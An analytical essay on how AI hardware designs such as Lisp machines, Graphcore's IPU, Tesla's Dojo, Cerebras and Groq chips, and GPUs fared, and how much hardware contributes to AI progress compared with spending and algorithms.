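Google could justify its first TPU because it already had plenty of work for the chip. Other companies announced designs at least as unusual, and some beat the standard chips of their day at certain tasks, but few customers used them. Their histories help show whether a novel design is enough to speed up AI.

### Lisp machines

In the 1970s and 1980s, most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language for working with symbols and lists. Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers, partly because a program needed extra instructions to check that two values were numbers before adding them. Engineers at MIT built a computer that stored a few extra bits with each value to record its type, so the processor could check the types while it added the values. The hardware also helped with garbage collection, which means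 finding memory that a program no longer needs.

Two companies grew out of this project, Lisp Machines Inc. in 1979 and Symbolics in 1980. Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines. The machines were meant to give each programmer a fast computer of their own instead of a share of a large one. The operating system was also written in Lisp, so programmers could inspect and change almost any part of it.

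The Symbolics 3600, a computer built to run Lisp and released in 1983, cost very roughly $100,000. By 1987, a general-purpose workstation from a company such as Sun cost perhaps $20,000 and ran Lisp well enough for most purposes. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year. Symbolics lasted until 1996, but its hardware business had shrunk long before.

Lisp machines fell behind general-purpose processors mainly because they sold in small numbers. All the makers together had sold only about 7,000 by 1988. Suppose that designing a new processor costs $30 million. That is about $4,300 per machine if 7,000 are sold, but about $43 if 700,000 are sold. Makers of general-purpose processors could afford new designs more often, and after a few generations their chips were fast enough to do in software the type checks that Lisp machines did in hardware.

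The Lisp machine declined before expert systems did, though the two declines overlapped. Expert systems were programs that applied hand-written rules taken from specialists, and many companies bought Lisp machines to develop them. Sales of the machines collapsed around 1987, but expert systems kept selling for some years, often in versions that ran on ordinary computers. They declined later, largely because the rules were expensive to maintain. Customers also kept buying Lisp software for their new Sun workstations after 1987, so they had not simply lost interest in AI. Disappointment with expert systems did hurt Symbolics as well, though nobody knows exactly how much.

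Lisp machines were not widely adopted because they cost too much. Integration was their strong point, since one company designed the processor, the operating system and the programming tools to work together.

### Graphcore

Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, designed a chip it called an intelligence processing unit, or IPU. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital invested $50 million in the company in 2017. In its announcement, *Partnering with Graphcore*, Sequoia promised a 100-fold performance improvement over the GPU without specifying the task or the GPU model.

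Each of the IPU's 1,216 cores had 256 kilobytes of its own very fast memory, or about 300 megabytes across the chip, but the IPU had no large external memory like a GPU's. The cores worked in rounds: each one calculated with the data in its own memory, then they all exchanged results. Every core could run a different program, so the chip was good at irregular calculations, on which a GPU wastes time because its cores work in lockstep.

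Jia, Tillman and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*, tested Graphcore's IPU at the investment firm Citadel, on a machine Graphcore lent them. The IPU's memory could deliver 45 terabytes per second in total, about 50 times what a GPU of the time got from its main memory. The IPU clearly beat NVIDIA's V100 in 32-bit matrix multiplication, but neither chip clearly won in the mix of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that most AI training was moving to. The IPU was a good chip, but it was nowhere near 100 times better at matrix multiplication, the most common operation in AI.

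Jia and colleagues correctly judged that 300 megabytes of memory per chip was enough for many of the models then in use, but this soon changed. About six months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, whose parameters take up 350 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than a thousand of these chips can hold.

Graphcore's second generation had 900 megabytes per chip. *Evaluating Emerging AI/ML Accelerators* (2023) gives its on-chip bandwidth as 47.5 terabytes per second. Each unit of four chips also had 448 gigabytes of ordinary external memory, but that delivered only 20 gigabytes per second. These are the best possible times for reading a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters once, which is what each token of a single answer requires:

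| Where the parameters are | Capacity, gigabytes | Time to read 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Four IPUs, on-chip memory | 3.6 | Model doesn't fit |
| Four IPUs, external memory | 448 | 7 seconds |
| 156 IPUs, on-chip memory | 140 | 0.02 milliseconds |
| Two A100 GPUs, 80 gigabytes each | 160 | 35 milliseconds |

An IPU owner could therefore use one unit, which produced a word every several seconds, or 39 units, which had just enough memory for the model and none for users' conversations. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the stored record of one 128,000-token conversation with a model of this size takes 42.9 gigabytes, which would require the memory of another 48 chips.

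Large batches make slow external memory less of a problem, but the IPU would need enormous ones. Peddie, in *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*, gives the chip's 16-bit peak as 250 trillion operations per second. By the roofline model, a unit of four chips that reads its parameters from external memory would need 50,000 operations per byte to reach its peak, compared with 295 for an H100. Language models also benefited little from the IPU's main strength, because most of their computation is large, regular multiplication, which GPUs already did well.

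One set of tests seems to contradict this. For *A Comprehensive Performance Study of Large Language Models on Novel AI Accelerators*, Emani, Foreman and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on several systems at Argonne National Laboratory. The model was too large for one IPU, so they split it over groups of four. They report that 16 IPUs outperformed 64 A100s.

The result that 16 of these newer IPUs outperformed 64 A100s is hard to believe as a comparison of chips. SiliconANGLE (2024) gives the peak of four such IPUs as 1.4 quadrillion operations per second, so 16 would peak at 5.6 quadrillion, while 64 A100s peak at about 20 quadrillion. Even running at their peak, the IPUs could have been faster only if the A100s ran below 28% of theirs. But another table in the same paper has four A100s training this model at 134,144 tokens per second, which would take 97%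 of their peak by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The two results don't fit together, and Emani and colleagues warn that number formats and batch sizes differed between the systems. Even if the IPUs were faster, the model was very small by 2023 standards.

Graphcore's investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it sold $2.7 million worth of products and lost $205 million before tax. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought the company in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. SoftBank has since invested another $457 million in Graphcore, according to Peddie, and assigned its engineers to a new chip called Izanagi.

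### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla presented Dojo in August 2021 as a computer for training its self-driving software. Tesla North (2021) reported the company's claims that Dojo was the world's fastest AI training computer and had four times the performance of existing systems at the same cost and in a fifth of the floor space. Musk said it should be working the next year.

The most original part of Tesla's Dojo was the training tile, which joined 25 D1 chips in one package the size of a silicon wafer. A full system, the Exapod, would have 120 tiles, or 3,000 chips, with a peak of 1.1 exaFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive*, published a week after the presentation, put the bandwidth between chips at about ten times that of competing designs. NVIDIA's racks later depended on fast links like these.

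Like the IPU, the D1 had only on-chip memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that an entire Exapod had 1.33 terabytes. That is 1.2 gigabytes for every quadrillion operations per second of peak speed, compared with 81 gigabytes for an H100. SemiAnalysis also noted that Tesla had only one tile running in a laboratory, hadn't yet connected tiles to each other, and had admitted that it hadn't solved the software problem.

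The schedule for Tesla's Dojo slipped repeatedly. In 2022 Tesla planned to finish its first Exapod by early 2023 and to build seven in all, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla’s Dojo, a timeline*. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, from June 2023, attributed the delays to problems with the chips and the system. Tesla also had to design a second chip just to connect the tiles to more memory.

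Tesla developed Dojo partly because of concerns about chip supply. In July 2023, Musk said Tesla would spend $1 billion on Dojo but wouldn't need it if NVIDIA could deliver enough chips, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla will spend $1 billion to build a ‘Dojo’*. Musk also called the project a long shot, and Tesla kept buying NVIDIA's GPUs.

A year later, Musk said that Dojo would match about 8,000 H100s by the end of 2024. 3DTested's *Elon Musk reveals photos of Dojo D1 Supercomputer cluster* quotes his assessment, "Not massive, but not trivial either." The peak of 8,000 H100s is 7.9 exaFLOP/s, almost the same as that of the seven planned Exapods, so Musk was probably comparing peaks. At about $31,000 each with networking, 8,000 H100s would have cost about $250 million. The planned $1 billion presumably also covered design work and later machines, but it is hard to see a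 fourfold cost advantage in these numbers. Tesla never published a benchmark that would settle whether Dojo had one.

Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025. Transport Topics quotes Musk as saying it made no sense to divide the company's resources between "two quite different AI chip designs". He expected Tesla's other line of chips, for its cars and robots, to be good enough for training too. Musk called Dojo's second generation "an evolutionary dead end", according to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*.

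Five months later, Musk revived the name. TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown* describes a plan for Dojo 3 as a chip for computing in space. Tesla included it in a roadmap in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* explains that the new chip will use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as NVIDIA's chips do, instead of the reliance on on-chip memory that made Dojo unusual. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) adds that Tesla gave no speed, memory size, manufacturing process or date. Lambert's *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* (2026) reports that another senior engineer left in August for DensityAI, a start-up that former members of the Dojo team built.

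As of late 2026, Dojo is a plan for a different chip. The original system's main problem was integration, because its memory, links and software took years to get working together. By then NVIDIA could supply more GPUs, so the shortage that had justified the project mattered less. Tesla's change of memory design is better evidence about the cause than most outside commentary, since the company knows how Dojo performed.

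### Extropic's thermodynamic chips

Extropic, an American start-up, is at a much earlier stage. In October 2025 it proposed a chip built from circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1, with a probability that the program can adjust. Many AI models produce text or images by calculating probabilities and then choosing at random according to them. Extropic's circuits would use the electrical noise in transistors to make the random choices directly, avoiding much of the arithmetic.

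Extropic estimated in its paper that such a chip could match a GPU on a simple image task while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The task was to generate pictures of clothing like those in Fashion-MNIST, a standard test set. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so the model has to make 784 pixels purely black or white. Extropic had made only a small prototype chip. It simulated the model on GPUs and calculated the energy that a full chip would need.

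This is a legitimate way to explore an idea, but it provides very little evidence about language models, which have billions of parameters and choose each token from a list of around 100,000. A simulation also can't show what share of a factory's chips would work, or how much energy the rest of the computer would use. Patel and Singh estimate that one access to external memory uses hundreds of times as much energy as an arithmetic operation. A chip that used almost no energy to make random choices would therefore save much less overall if it had to fetch a large model's parameters from external memory. If Extropic kept all the parameters on the chip, it would face the same limit on memory capacity as Graphcore.

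If the saving carried over in full, the total cost in the GPT-3 training example would fall by about 10%, because electricity was only about a tenth of it. This assumes that the new chips did as much work per dollar of purchase price as H100s. The gain would be small except where power is scarce, and a start-up making its first chips in small numbers would probably find it harder to match H100s on purchase price than on energy use.

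Extropic may still succeed. Two other unconventional approaches are neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, and photonic chips, which calculate with light. Patel and Singh conclude in their August 2026 survey that both are promising but not ready for production at the scale of the leading models.

### Why case histories are weak evidence

Graphcore's failure has at least three proposed explanations, though almost any weakness can look like the cause once a company has failed. Alliance News reported that the company blamed the wider economy for weak demand. Peddie considers the architecture sound and blames customers' investment in NVIDIA's software, which made switching too expensive. According to XPU.pub (2024), the IPU wasn't significantly better than NVIDIA's chips overall, had less complete software, and was poorly suited to models as they grew.

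The arithmetic above favours the last explanation for language models, but it can't show that Graphcore would have done well with more memory. Comparing it with companies that succeeded helps a little:

- **Poor software** can't be a sufficient cause. Outside customers struggled with Amazon's Trainium2, and it still sold in very large numbers because Anthropic had engineers to write code for it.
- **A large in-house customer** isn't a sufficient condition for success. Google had one for the TPU, but Tesla had one for Dojo too.
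- **Reliance on on-chip memory** isn't always fatal. Cerebras and Groq built businesses on fast answers from such chips, and Amazon's new Trainium3SR puts one next to an ordinary accelerator.

Adoption seems to depend on the combination of a large enough advantage and customers willing to do the software work. Trainium2 had a low price and such a customer, while Graphcore had too few customers and too small an advantage to attract more. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a handful of cases that could probably support other explanations too.

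Predictions are better evidence than later explanations because they can't be fitted to the outcome. In 2021, *Comparison of Graphcore IPUs and Nvidia GPUs for cosmology applications* warned that the IPU's small memory might become a bottleneck for large neural networks. That year, SemiAnalysis wrote that too little on-chip memory had already led to very poor performance and cost at Graphcore, and it expected similar trouble at Tesla.

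In the same article, SemiAnalysis also said that Dojo's design could bring a tenfold advantage in training very large models. In June 2023, two years before Tesla gave up on Dojo, SemiAnalysis expected the investment to work out well because GPUs ran image-recognition models inefficiently and Dojo suited those models. It was right about Dojo's weaknesses but too optimistic about what Tesla could do despite them.

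The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember Lisp machines, Graphcore and Dojo for their large promises and expensive failures, but few people write about conventional chips that sold badly. Suppose that companies announce 100 novel designs and 50 conventional ones, and that 90% of each kind fail. A list of all the failures would contain 90 novel designs and 45 conventional ones, and a list of the famous failures might contain only novel ones. A reader would conclude that novel designs are more likely to fail, even though the failure rate is the same for both.

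A fair test would start from a full list of the accelerators that companies announced in a given period, including the ones they cancelled quietly. It would then need:

1. the claim at launch, with the task and the baseline;
2. ratings of each design's price, memory, software and supply, made by people who don't know what happened to it;
3. one measure of adoption for every chip, such as its share of all AI computing power five years after launch;
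4. the same information for conventional chips from the same years.

No published study appears to have tracked which AI accelerators announced as breakthroughs were widely adopted. Some of the data exists, because Peddie's firm sells a tracking service that covers 152 AI processors and 291 products, with their specifications. Researchers would have to add how many of each are in use, which many companies keep secret, and check that the list includes abandoned projects.

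Even a complete list might not be enough to separate the effects of cost, reliability, integration and supply on adoption. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, a study needs about ten successes for each cause it tries to separate. Four causes would require 40 successful chips, which is probably more than the industry has produced. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators, so only a few other designs can have sold very well. Tesla's D1 would also be hard to classify as a success or a failure, because Tesla installed some of the chips but never sold any.

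## Cases where machine design changed which models were built

Lisp machines, Graphcore's IPU and Tesla's Dojo had unusual designs and few users. Some other machines changed AI research a great deal because their users began building kinds of models they had not built before. These cases are the best evidence that a machine's design matters beyond its effect on price. The usual objection is that the machine only made one kind of work affordable, which explains some of the cases much better than others.

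### The hardware lottery

The AI researcher Sara Hooker gave the argument its usual name in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker writes that an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit that hardware and software can look like a failure for decades.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had networks with several layers and backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter during training. Training takes huge numbers of multiplications that could run at the same time, but the processors of the day did them mostly one after another. Hooker calls the years that followed "lost decades". They ended when researchers turned to GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, so she considers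 their suitability for neural networks a fluke.

We can fairly easily check whether GPUs changed which networks people could train. Checking whether better ideas lost for lack of a suitable chip is much harder, as Hooker admits, because nobody knows how those ideas would have done on hardware built for them. One of her examples is capsule networks, a design for image recognition whose calculations ran slowly on existing accelerators. It is unclear whether they would have succeeded on more suitable chips.

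*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. It warns that chips designed for transformers, the standard type of language model, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it several times. Text diffusion may be a poor example because the model works on many tokens at once and so does more arithmetic for each parameter it reads, which suits GPUs.

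### Neural networks on GPUs, 2005 to 2013

GPUs could not change which models were built until they had usable software. Programmers were already running small neural networks on them in 2005, but the gains were modest. Every calculation had to be rewritten as a drawing task until NVIDIA released CUDA, its general programming language for GPUs, in 2007.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network. Published examples typically had 2 to 4 million parameters, and the three researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million. A GTX 280 graphics card cut the training time from several weeks to about a day. In their largest test, the card was around 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, and they called the CPU method impractical for a model of that size.

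A year later, Lee and colleagues found that the same card was on average only 2.5 times as fast as a newer CPU when they tuned the programs for both. Raina and colleagues used well-optimised CPU libraries, but some of their 70-fold gain probably comes from a weak baseline.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) ran a cleaner test in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, because they used plain networks and ordinary backpropagation, both decades old. Their best network had 12 million parameters and trained for 114.5 hours on one GTX 280. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier method, a more complicated one, misread 39. They concluded that advances in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms.

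They also wrote that training big networks of this kind on CPUs was "next to impossible". They measured a 40-fold speed-up for the main calculations, so training on a CPU would have taken up to 191 days. If the true advantage over well-tuned CPU code was only fivefold, it would have taken 24 days, which is slow but possible. A fivefold speed-up would still matter to a researcher who has to try many versions of a network.

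In 2012, AlexNet, a network built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, a result that convinced most of the field. It trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures for five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. The network was too big for one GPU's 3 gigabytes of memory, so its designers split it into two halves that exchanged results only at certain layers. They wrote that GPU memory and training time were the main limits on its size. The large set of labelled pictures and new ways to prevent overfitting (memorising the training examples) also contributed to its success.

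CPUs could train very large networks too, if a company had enough of them. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of that size on three servers with four GPUs each. (Hooker describes the later system as two CPU cores and four GPUs, which doesn't match their paper.)

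| Year | Network | Machine | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Deep belief network, 100 million parameters | 1 GPU | About a day |
| 2010 | Handwritten digits, 12 million parameters | 1 GPU | 4.8 days |
| 2012 | Unlabelled pictures, 1 billion connections | 16,000 CPU cores | 3 days |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 2 GPUs | 5 to 6 days |
| 2013 | Unlabelled pictures, 1 billion parameters | 12 GPUs | A couple of days |
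| 2013 | Unlabelled pictures, 11 billion parameters | Up to 64 GPUs | A few days |

Training a billion-parameter network took 3,000 machine-days on the CPU cluster, while the same kind of job took about 6 on the GPU servers, roughly one five-hundredth of the machine time. That explains why a company with a huge cluster trained such networks first, and why a university group could follow a year later. Networks of this size were already possible without GPUs, but GPUs let far more people train them.

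But GPUs didn't cut the cost of all programs equally. If they had made every calculation 2.5 times cheaper, researchers would have had little reason to switch from other methods to neural networks. The switch made sense because GPUs cut the cost of the multiplications in neural networks much more than the cost of most other work. This kind of change in relative prices is close to what Hooker means by a lottery.

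Hardware also influenced the details of the networks. The first GPU program that Coates and colleagues wrote reached 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than 1,000 billion. They then changed the network so that all the artificial neurons in a block received input from the same patch of the picture, which turned the calculation into dense matrix multiplication. On the GTX 680, the main steps then ran at 700 to 890 billion operations per second. They also needed a fast connection between servers, because copying a gigabyte of parameters over ordinary Ethernet took at least 8 seconds, while calculating the adjustments for one picture took milliseconds.

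### Why larger models need larger groups of GPUs

The size of the scale-up domain may influence today's models in a similar way. The argument has three steps:

1. The parameters and the stored conversations both have to be in fast memory. If the parameters don't fit in one scale-up domain, the GPUs have to exchange results over the slower network for every token.
2. If the parameters only just fit, there is little room for conversations. The system can then serve only a few people at once, and each token is expensive.
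3. A larger domain can share one copy of the parameters among more GPUs, so each GPU has more memory left for conversations.

Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,488 gigabytes in 4-bit form (4.25 bits each, including scaling factors), so they would fit on eight Rubin GPUs.

The conversations need memory too. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the stored record at 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek R1. If Kimi K3 needed the same amount, a 200,000-token conversation would take 14 gigabytes:

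| | 8 Rubin GPUs | 72 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory, gigabytes | 2,304 | 20,736 |
| Share taken up by the parameters | 65% | 7% |
| Left for conversations, gigabytes | 816 | 19,248 |
| Conversations of 200,000 tokens | 58 | 1,369 |
| Conversations per GPU | 7 | 19 |

In this example the model can run without the rack, but the rack holds 2.6 times as many conversations per GPU, which is a cost advantage. Rubin's 3-bit format would reduce that advantage by making room for 86 conversations on eight GPUs instead of 58. The example also ignores copies of experts and other working data, which take up additional memory.

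The difference is larger for models that nobody has released yet. With half the memory kept free for conversations, eight GPUs can hold a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters, and 72 can hold one of about 19.5 trillion. A laboratory that can only serve its models on groups of eight has a good reason not to train a 10-trillion-parameter model, because spreading it over several groups would make the answers slow, expensive, or both.

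Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, calculated how much the links could limit speed. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, which take up 1 byte each on the way out and 2 on the way back:

- That makes 3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes, or about 6 megabytes per layer. A network that carries 50 gigabytes per second takes 121 microseconds to send it.
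- The system works on two batches in turn, so each layer takes twice as long, or 242 microseconds.
- With 61 layers, one token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which gives 67 tokens per second.
- The links in a GB200 rack carry 900 gigabytes per second, so the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second.

These are theoretical maximums, and Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody had tested the higher one. Even the lower one could be raised without changing the model. Using 16 tokens per GPU instead of 32 would halve the data to send and double the ceiling to about 135 tokens per second. The machine would run less efficiently, so this too is mostly a matter of cost.

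Members of an online forum debated in 2025 whether the move from groups of 8 GPUs to groups of 72 was a one-off gain. One argued that it fixed a flaw in earlier systems, whose groups of 8 had become too small for the models that companies could afford to train, especially reasoning models, which write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. This member thought 72 would be large enough, so the next increase in size should help less. Another member saw only ordinary improvements in Blackwell, and argued that older Hopper GPUs could also have worked in groups of 72 if NVIDIA had allowed it. This member expected further gains to come from shorter number formats.

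A later forum post weakens the one-off view with a forecast that companies without Google's TPUs will need NVIDIA's planned NVL576 rack, which has 144 GPU packages, to serve the next size of flagship model to all their users. Google's customers already have larger groups of chips, as a pod of seventh-generation TPUs holds up to 9,216, according to the newsletter Turing Post. The gain seems to be one-off only for a given size of model. Kimi K3 takes up 7% of a Rubin rack, so models could grow several times larger before 72 GPUs became a tight fit. With the smaller MiniMax M3, ordinary servers still gave more output per dollar than racks.

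### Cerebras, Groq and very fast answers

Graphcore's small on-chip memory was poorly suited to large language models. Cerebras and Groq chips have the same weakness, but the companies found customers by offering faster responses. Their chips keep a model's parameters in fast on-chip memory, which shortens the wait for each token. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer, while Groq's chips are much smaller and an operator links hundreds of them.

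| | Memory | Needed for Kimi K3's parameters alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 288 gigabytes | 6 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 gigabytes | 34 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 gigabytes | 2,975, or 12 racks |

The Groq 3 reads its memory at 150 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA, and a Rubin GPU reads its memory at 22 terabytes per second, according to 3dtested. At those speeds, the Groq chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while the Rubin GPU, which holds 576 times as much, needs 13 milliseconds.

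In a test by Artificial Analysis, a rack of 256 Groq chips called Groq 3 LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second on the model Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. NVIDIA says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. OpenAI's Codex-Spark, a programming model that runs on Cerebras chips, reaches about 1,200 tokens per second, according to Turing Post.

GPUs may be able to match these speeds. In 8-bit form, Gemma's parameters take up 31 gigabytes. Eight Rubin GPUs can together read 176 terabytes per second, enough to read the parameters about 5,700 times per second. Reading the long conversation would lower that number, but speculative decoding would produce more tokens per reading. The gap probably comes mostly from waits between GPUs and between programs, and software like TileRT can shorten some of these waits.

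A start-up called Taalas has built the parameters of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits of a chip. Turing Post reports a speed of 16,000 to 17,000 tokens per second for each user. The first version stores most parameters in 3 bits, which makes the answers measurably worse. A model the size of DeepSeek R1 would need about 30 different chips. To change the model, Taalas has to make new chips, which takes about two months. The company's chief executive says that customers have to commit to a model for a year, which would make the chip a poor fit for those who want the newest model every few months.

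NVIDIA licensed technology from Groq, a competitor, and hired its founder and its president in a deal that 3dtested values at $20 billion. NVIDIA now sells the LPX rack of Groq chips to run alongside the Vera Rubin NVL72. In CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*, an NVIDIA executive explained that the GPUs supply the large memory and the Groq chips the speed. ServeTheHome reported from an August 2026 conference talk that the pairing makes up for Rubin's steep drop in output at high speeds per user. The racks are in full production, and Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* names Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as the first customers.

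Cerebras's revenue rose 55% to $211 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cloud revenue more than tripled from a year earlier to $142 million, while hardware sales fell to $69 million. The company's shares rose 17% after the results and a new agreement with Microsoft, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026). *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agreement could start to bring in revenue in early 2027.

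Even so, NVIDIA's latest quarterly revenue was about 550 times as large. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reported that Cerebras had a gross margin of 20%, compared with the 35.7% that analysts expected. The accounting for customer warrants reduced reported revenue by $36 million, which may explain some of the shortfall. But the low margin also suggests that these fast answers are expensive to produce, and that customers don't yet pay enough extra to make them very profitable.

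### Do faster answers allow new uses?

NVIDIA argues that AI agents need such speeds. An executive quoted in Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* set a target of up to 1,500 tokens per second for agents that communicate with each other. A rate of 100 tokens per second is enough for a human reader but, in Techzine's word, "glacial" for agents.

Generating 1,500 tokens per second instead of 100 could save a programmer roughly 19 minutes in a session of 300 requests. The median request in the AgentX recordings produced 413 tokens of output, so such a session would produce about 124,000 tokens, which takes 21 minutes at the slower speed and 1.4 minutes at the faster one. At the price of $45 per million tokens that 3dtested reports as NVIDIA's target, the output would cost about $5.60, which many employers would pay to save that time.

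But the programmer also waits while the agent runs tests and other programs. If those take 20 minutes, the session shrinks from 41 minutes to 21, which makes it about twice as fast, not 15 times. The programmer is still doing the same work as before, so for this use the added speed makes the product better, at a higher price.

Suppose a voice assistant has to reply within one second, and its model has to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning first. At 100 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 10 seconds, and if the old machines can't go faster, buying more of them doesn't help. At 1,500 tokens per second, it takes 0.7 seconds. With the old machines, the company would have had to use a smaller model or less reasoning.

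This is the best argument that fast chips allow new uses, but there is little evidence yet of products that depend on the speed. Growing revenue at Cerebras shows that customers want speed, but not that they are doing anything they couldn't do on slower chips.

### How DeepSeek designed a model around its chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. The H800's links to other GPUs in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 900 on the H100. Zhao and colleagues explain how this and other limits influenced the model and its training.

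The clearest example is a rule DeepSeek built into V3 to limit network traffic, which lets each token use experts on at most four servers. DeepSeek spread the model's 256 experts over eight servers in groups of 32, and each token uses eight experts. If those were on eight different servers, the GPUs would have to send the token over the slow network between servers eight times. Under the rule, they send it at most four times, once to each server, and faster links inside the server pass it to the right GPUs. This halves the worst-case traffic on the slow network.

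The export restrictions only partly explain this rule, which would also have been useful on unrestricted H100s. Within a server, the links between H800s are four times as fast in each direction as the network between servers. With H100s, they would be nine times as fast. DeepSeek needed the rule because only eight GPUs shared the fast links. In a GB200 rack, a group of 64 GPUs could hold all the experts, and the rule would have little purpose.

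The slower links do explain why DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share each multiplication and constantly exchange results. Two other features would have saved money on almost any machine. V3 compresses its record of each conversation, which takes up about a seventh as much memory per token as Llama 3.1 405B's. DeepSeek also trained it in 8-bit arithmetic, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% in tests on smaller models.

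DeepSeek also left a number format out of V3 because its chips didn't support it. Its engineers had developed LogFMT, which spaces values on a logarithmic scale, to compress the data that GPUs send each other. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. But the GPUs had no circuits for the conversion, and doing it in software could have added 50% to 100% to the overhead. DeepSeek asked chip designers to support such formats directly. This is a small but unusually well-documented example of Hooker's hardware lottery, because the same engineers measured both the format's quality and its overhead.

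### When a lower cost explains the change

The reply about cost explains a case when people can state what the same job costs on both machines, and when those costs account for what they did. The billion-parameter networks of 2012 and 2013 meet this test. LogFMT does too, because its overhead of 50% to 100% counts as a cost and was high enough to make DeepSeek drop the idea. That overhead, however, has nothing to do with the average cost of a token.

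The engineer still has to know which part of the old machine keeps the voice assistant from meeting its one-second deadline, and whether new software could remove that limit. Calling the old machine's price infinite doesn't provide this information.

A single figure for cost per token also can't explain what happened with GPUs, and perhaps with large racks. Explaining these changes by cost requires a separate price for each kind of calculation, including those in models that nobody has built yet. These prices can be hard to get, as with capsule networks. Without a measured price for running them on a chip designed for them, saying that they were too expensive doesn't explain why they lost out to other models.

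## How much of AI progress comes from hardware

GPUs made large neural networks affordable, but budgets and algorithms have also grown a great deal since then. To estimate how much each contributes, researchers usually treat progress as a product of several factors. For training a model:

> effective computing = spending × peak operations per dollar × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

The product of the first three factors is the number of operations that go into the model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation achieves compared with some earlier year. If a new method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Researchers usually measure it as the progress left after they account for computing power, so it includes the effect of better training data and any errors in the other factors.

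Factors that multiply are easiest to compare by counting doublings. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so it contributes twice as much growth as a twofold gain.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in spending on computing at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Peak performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. With OpenAI's spending and constant utilisation, the accounting looks like this:

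| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3 | 1.6 | 33% |
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Utilisation | 1 (assumed) | 0 | 0% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6 | 2.6 | 54% |
| Effective computing | 27 | 4.7 | |

Hardware accounts for about an eighth of the growth in this example. That share is very rough, because the sixfold estimate ranges from 1 (no improvement) to 50, which would make hardware's share 27% or 7% respectively. The spending figure also includes research and serving customers, as well as training.

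### More chips and better chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and its data help to separate the effect of spending from that of better hardware. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Over three years, performance therefore doubled four times and cost three times, so three of the four doublings came from higher spending and one from better chips.

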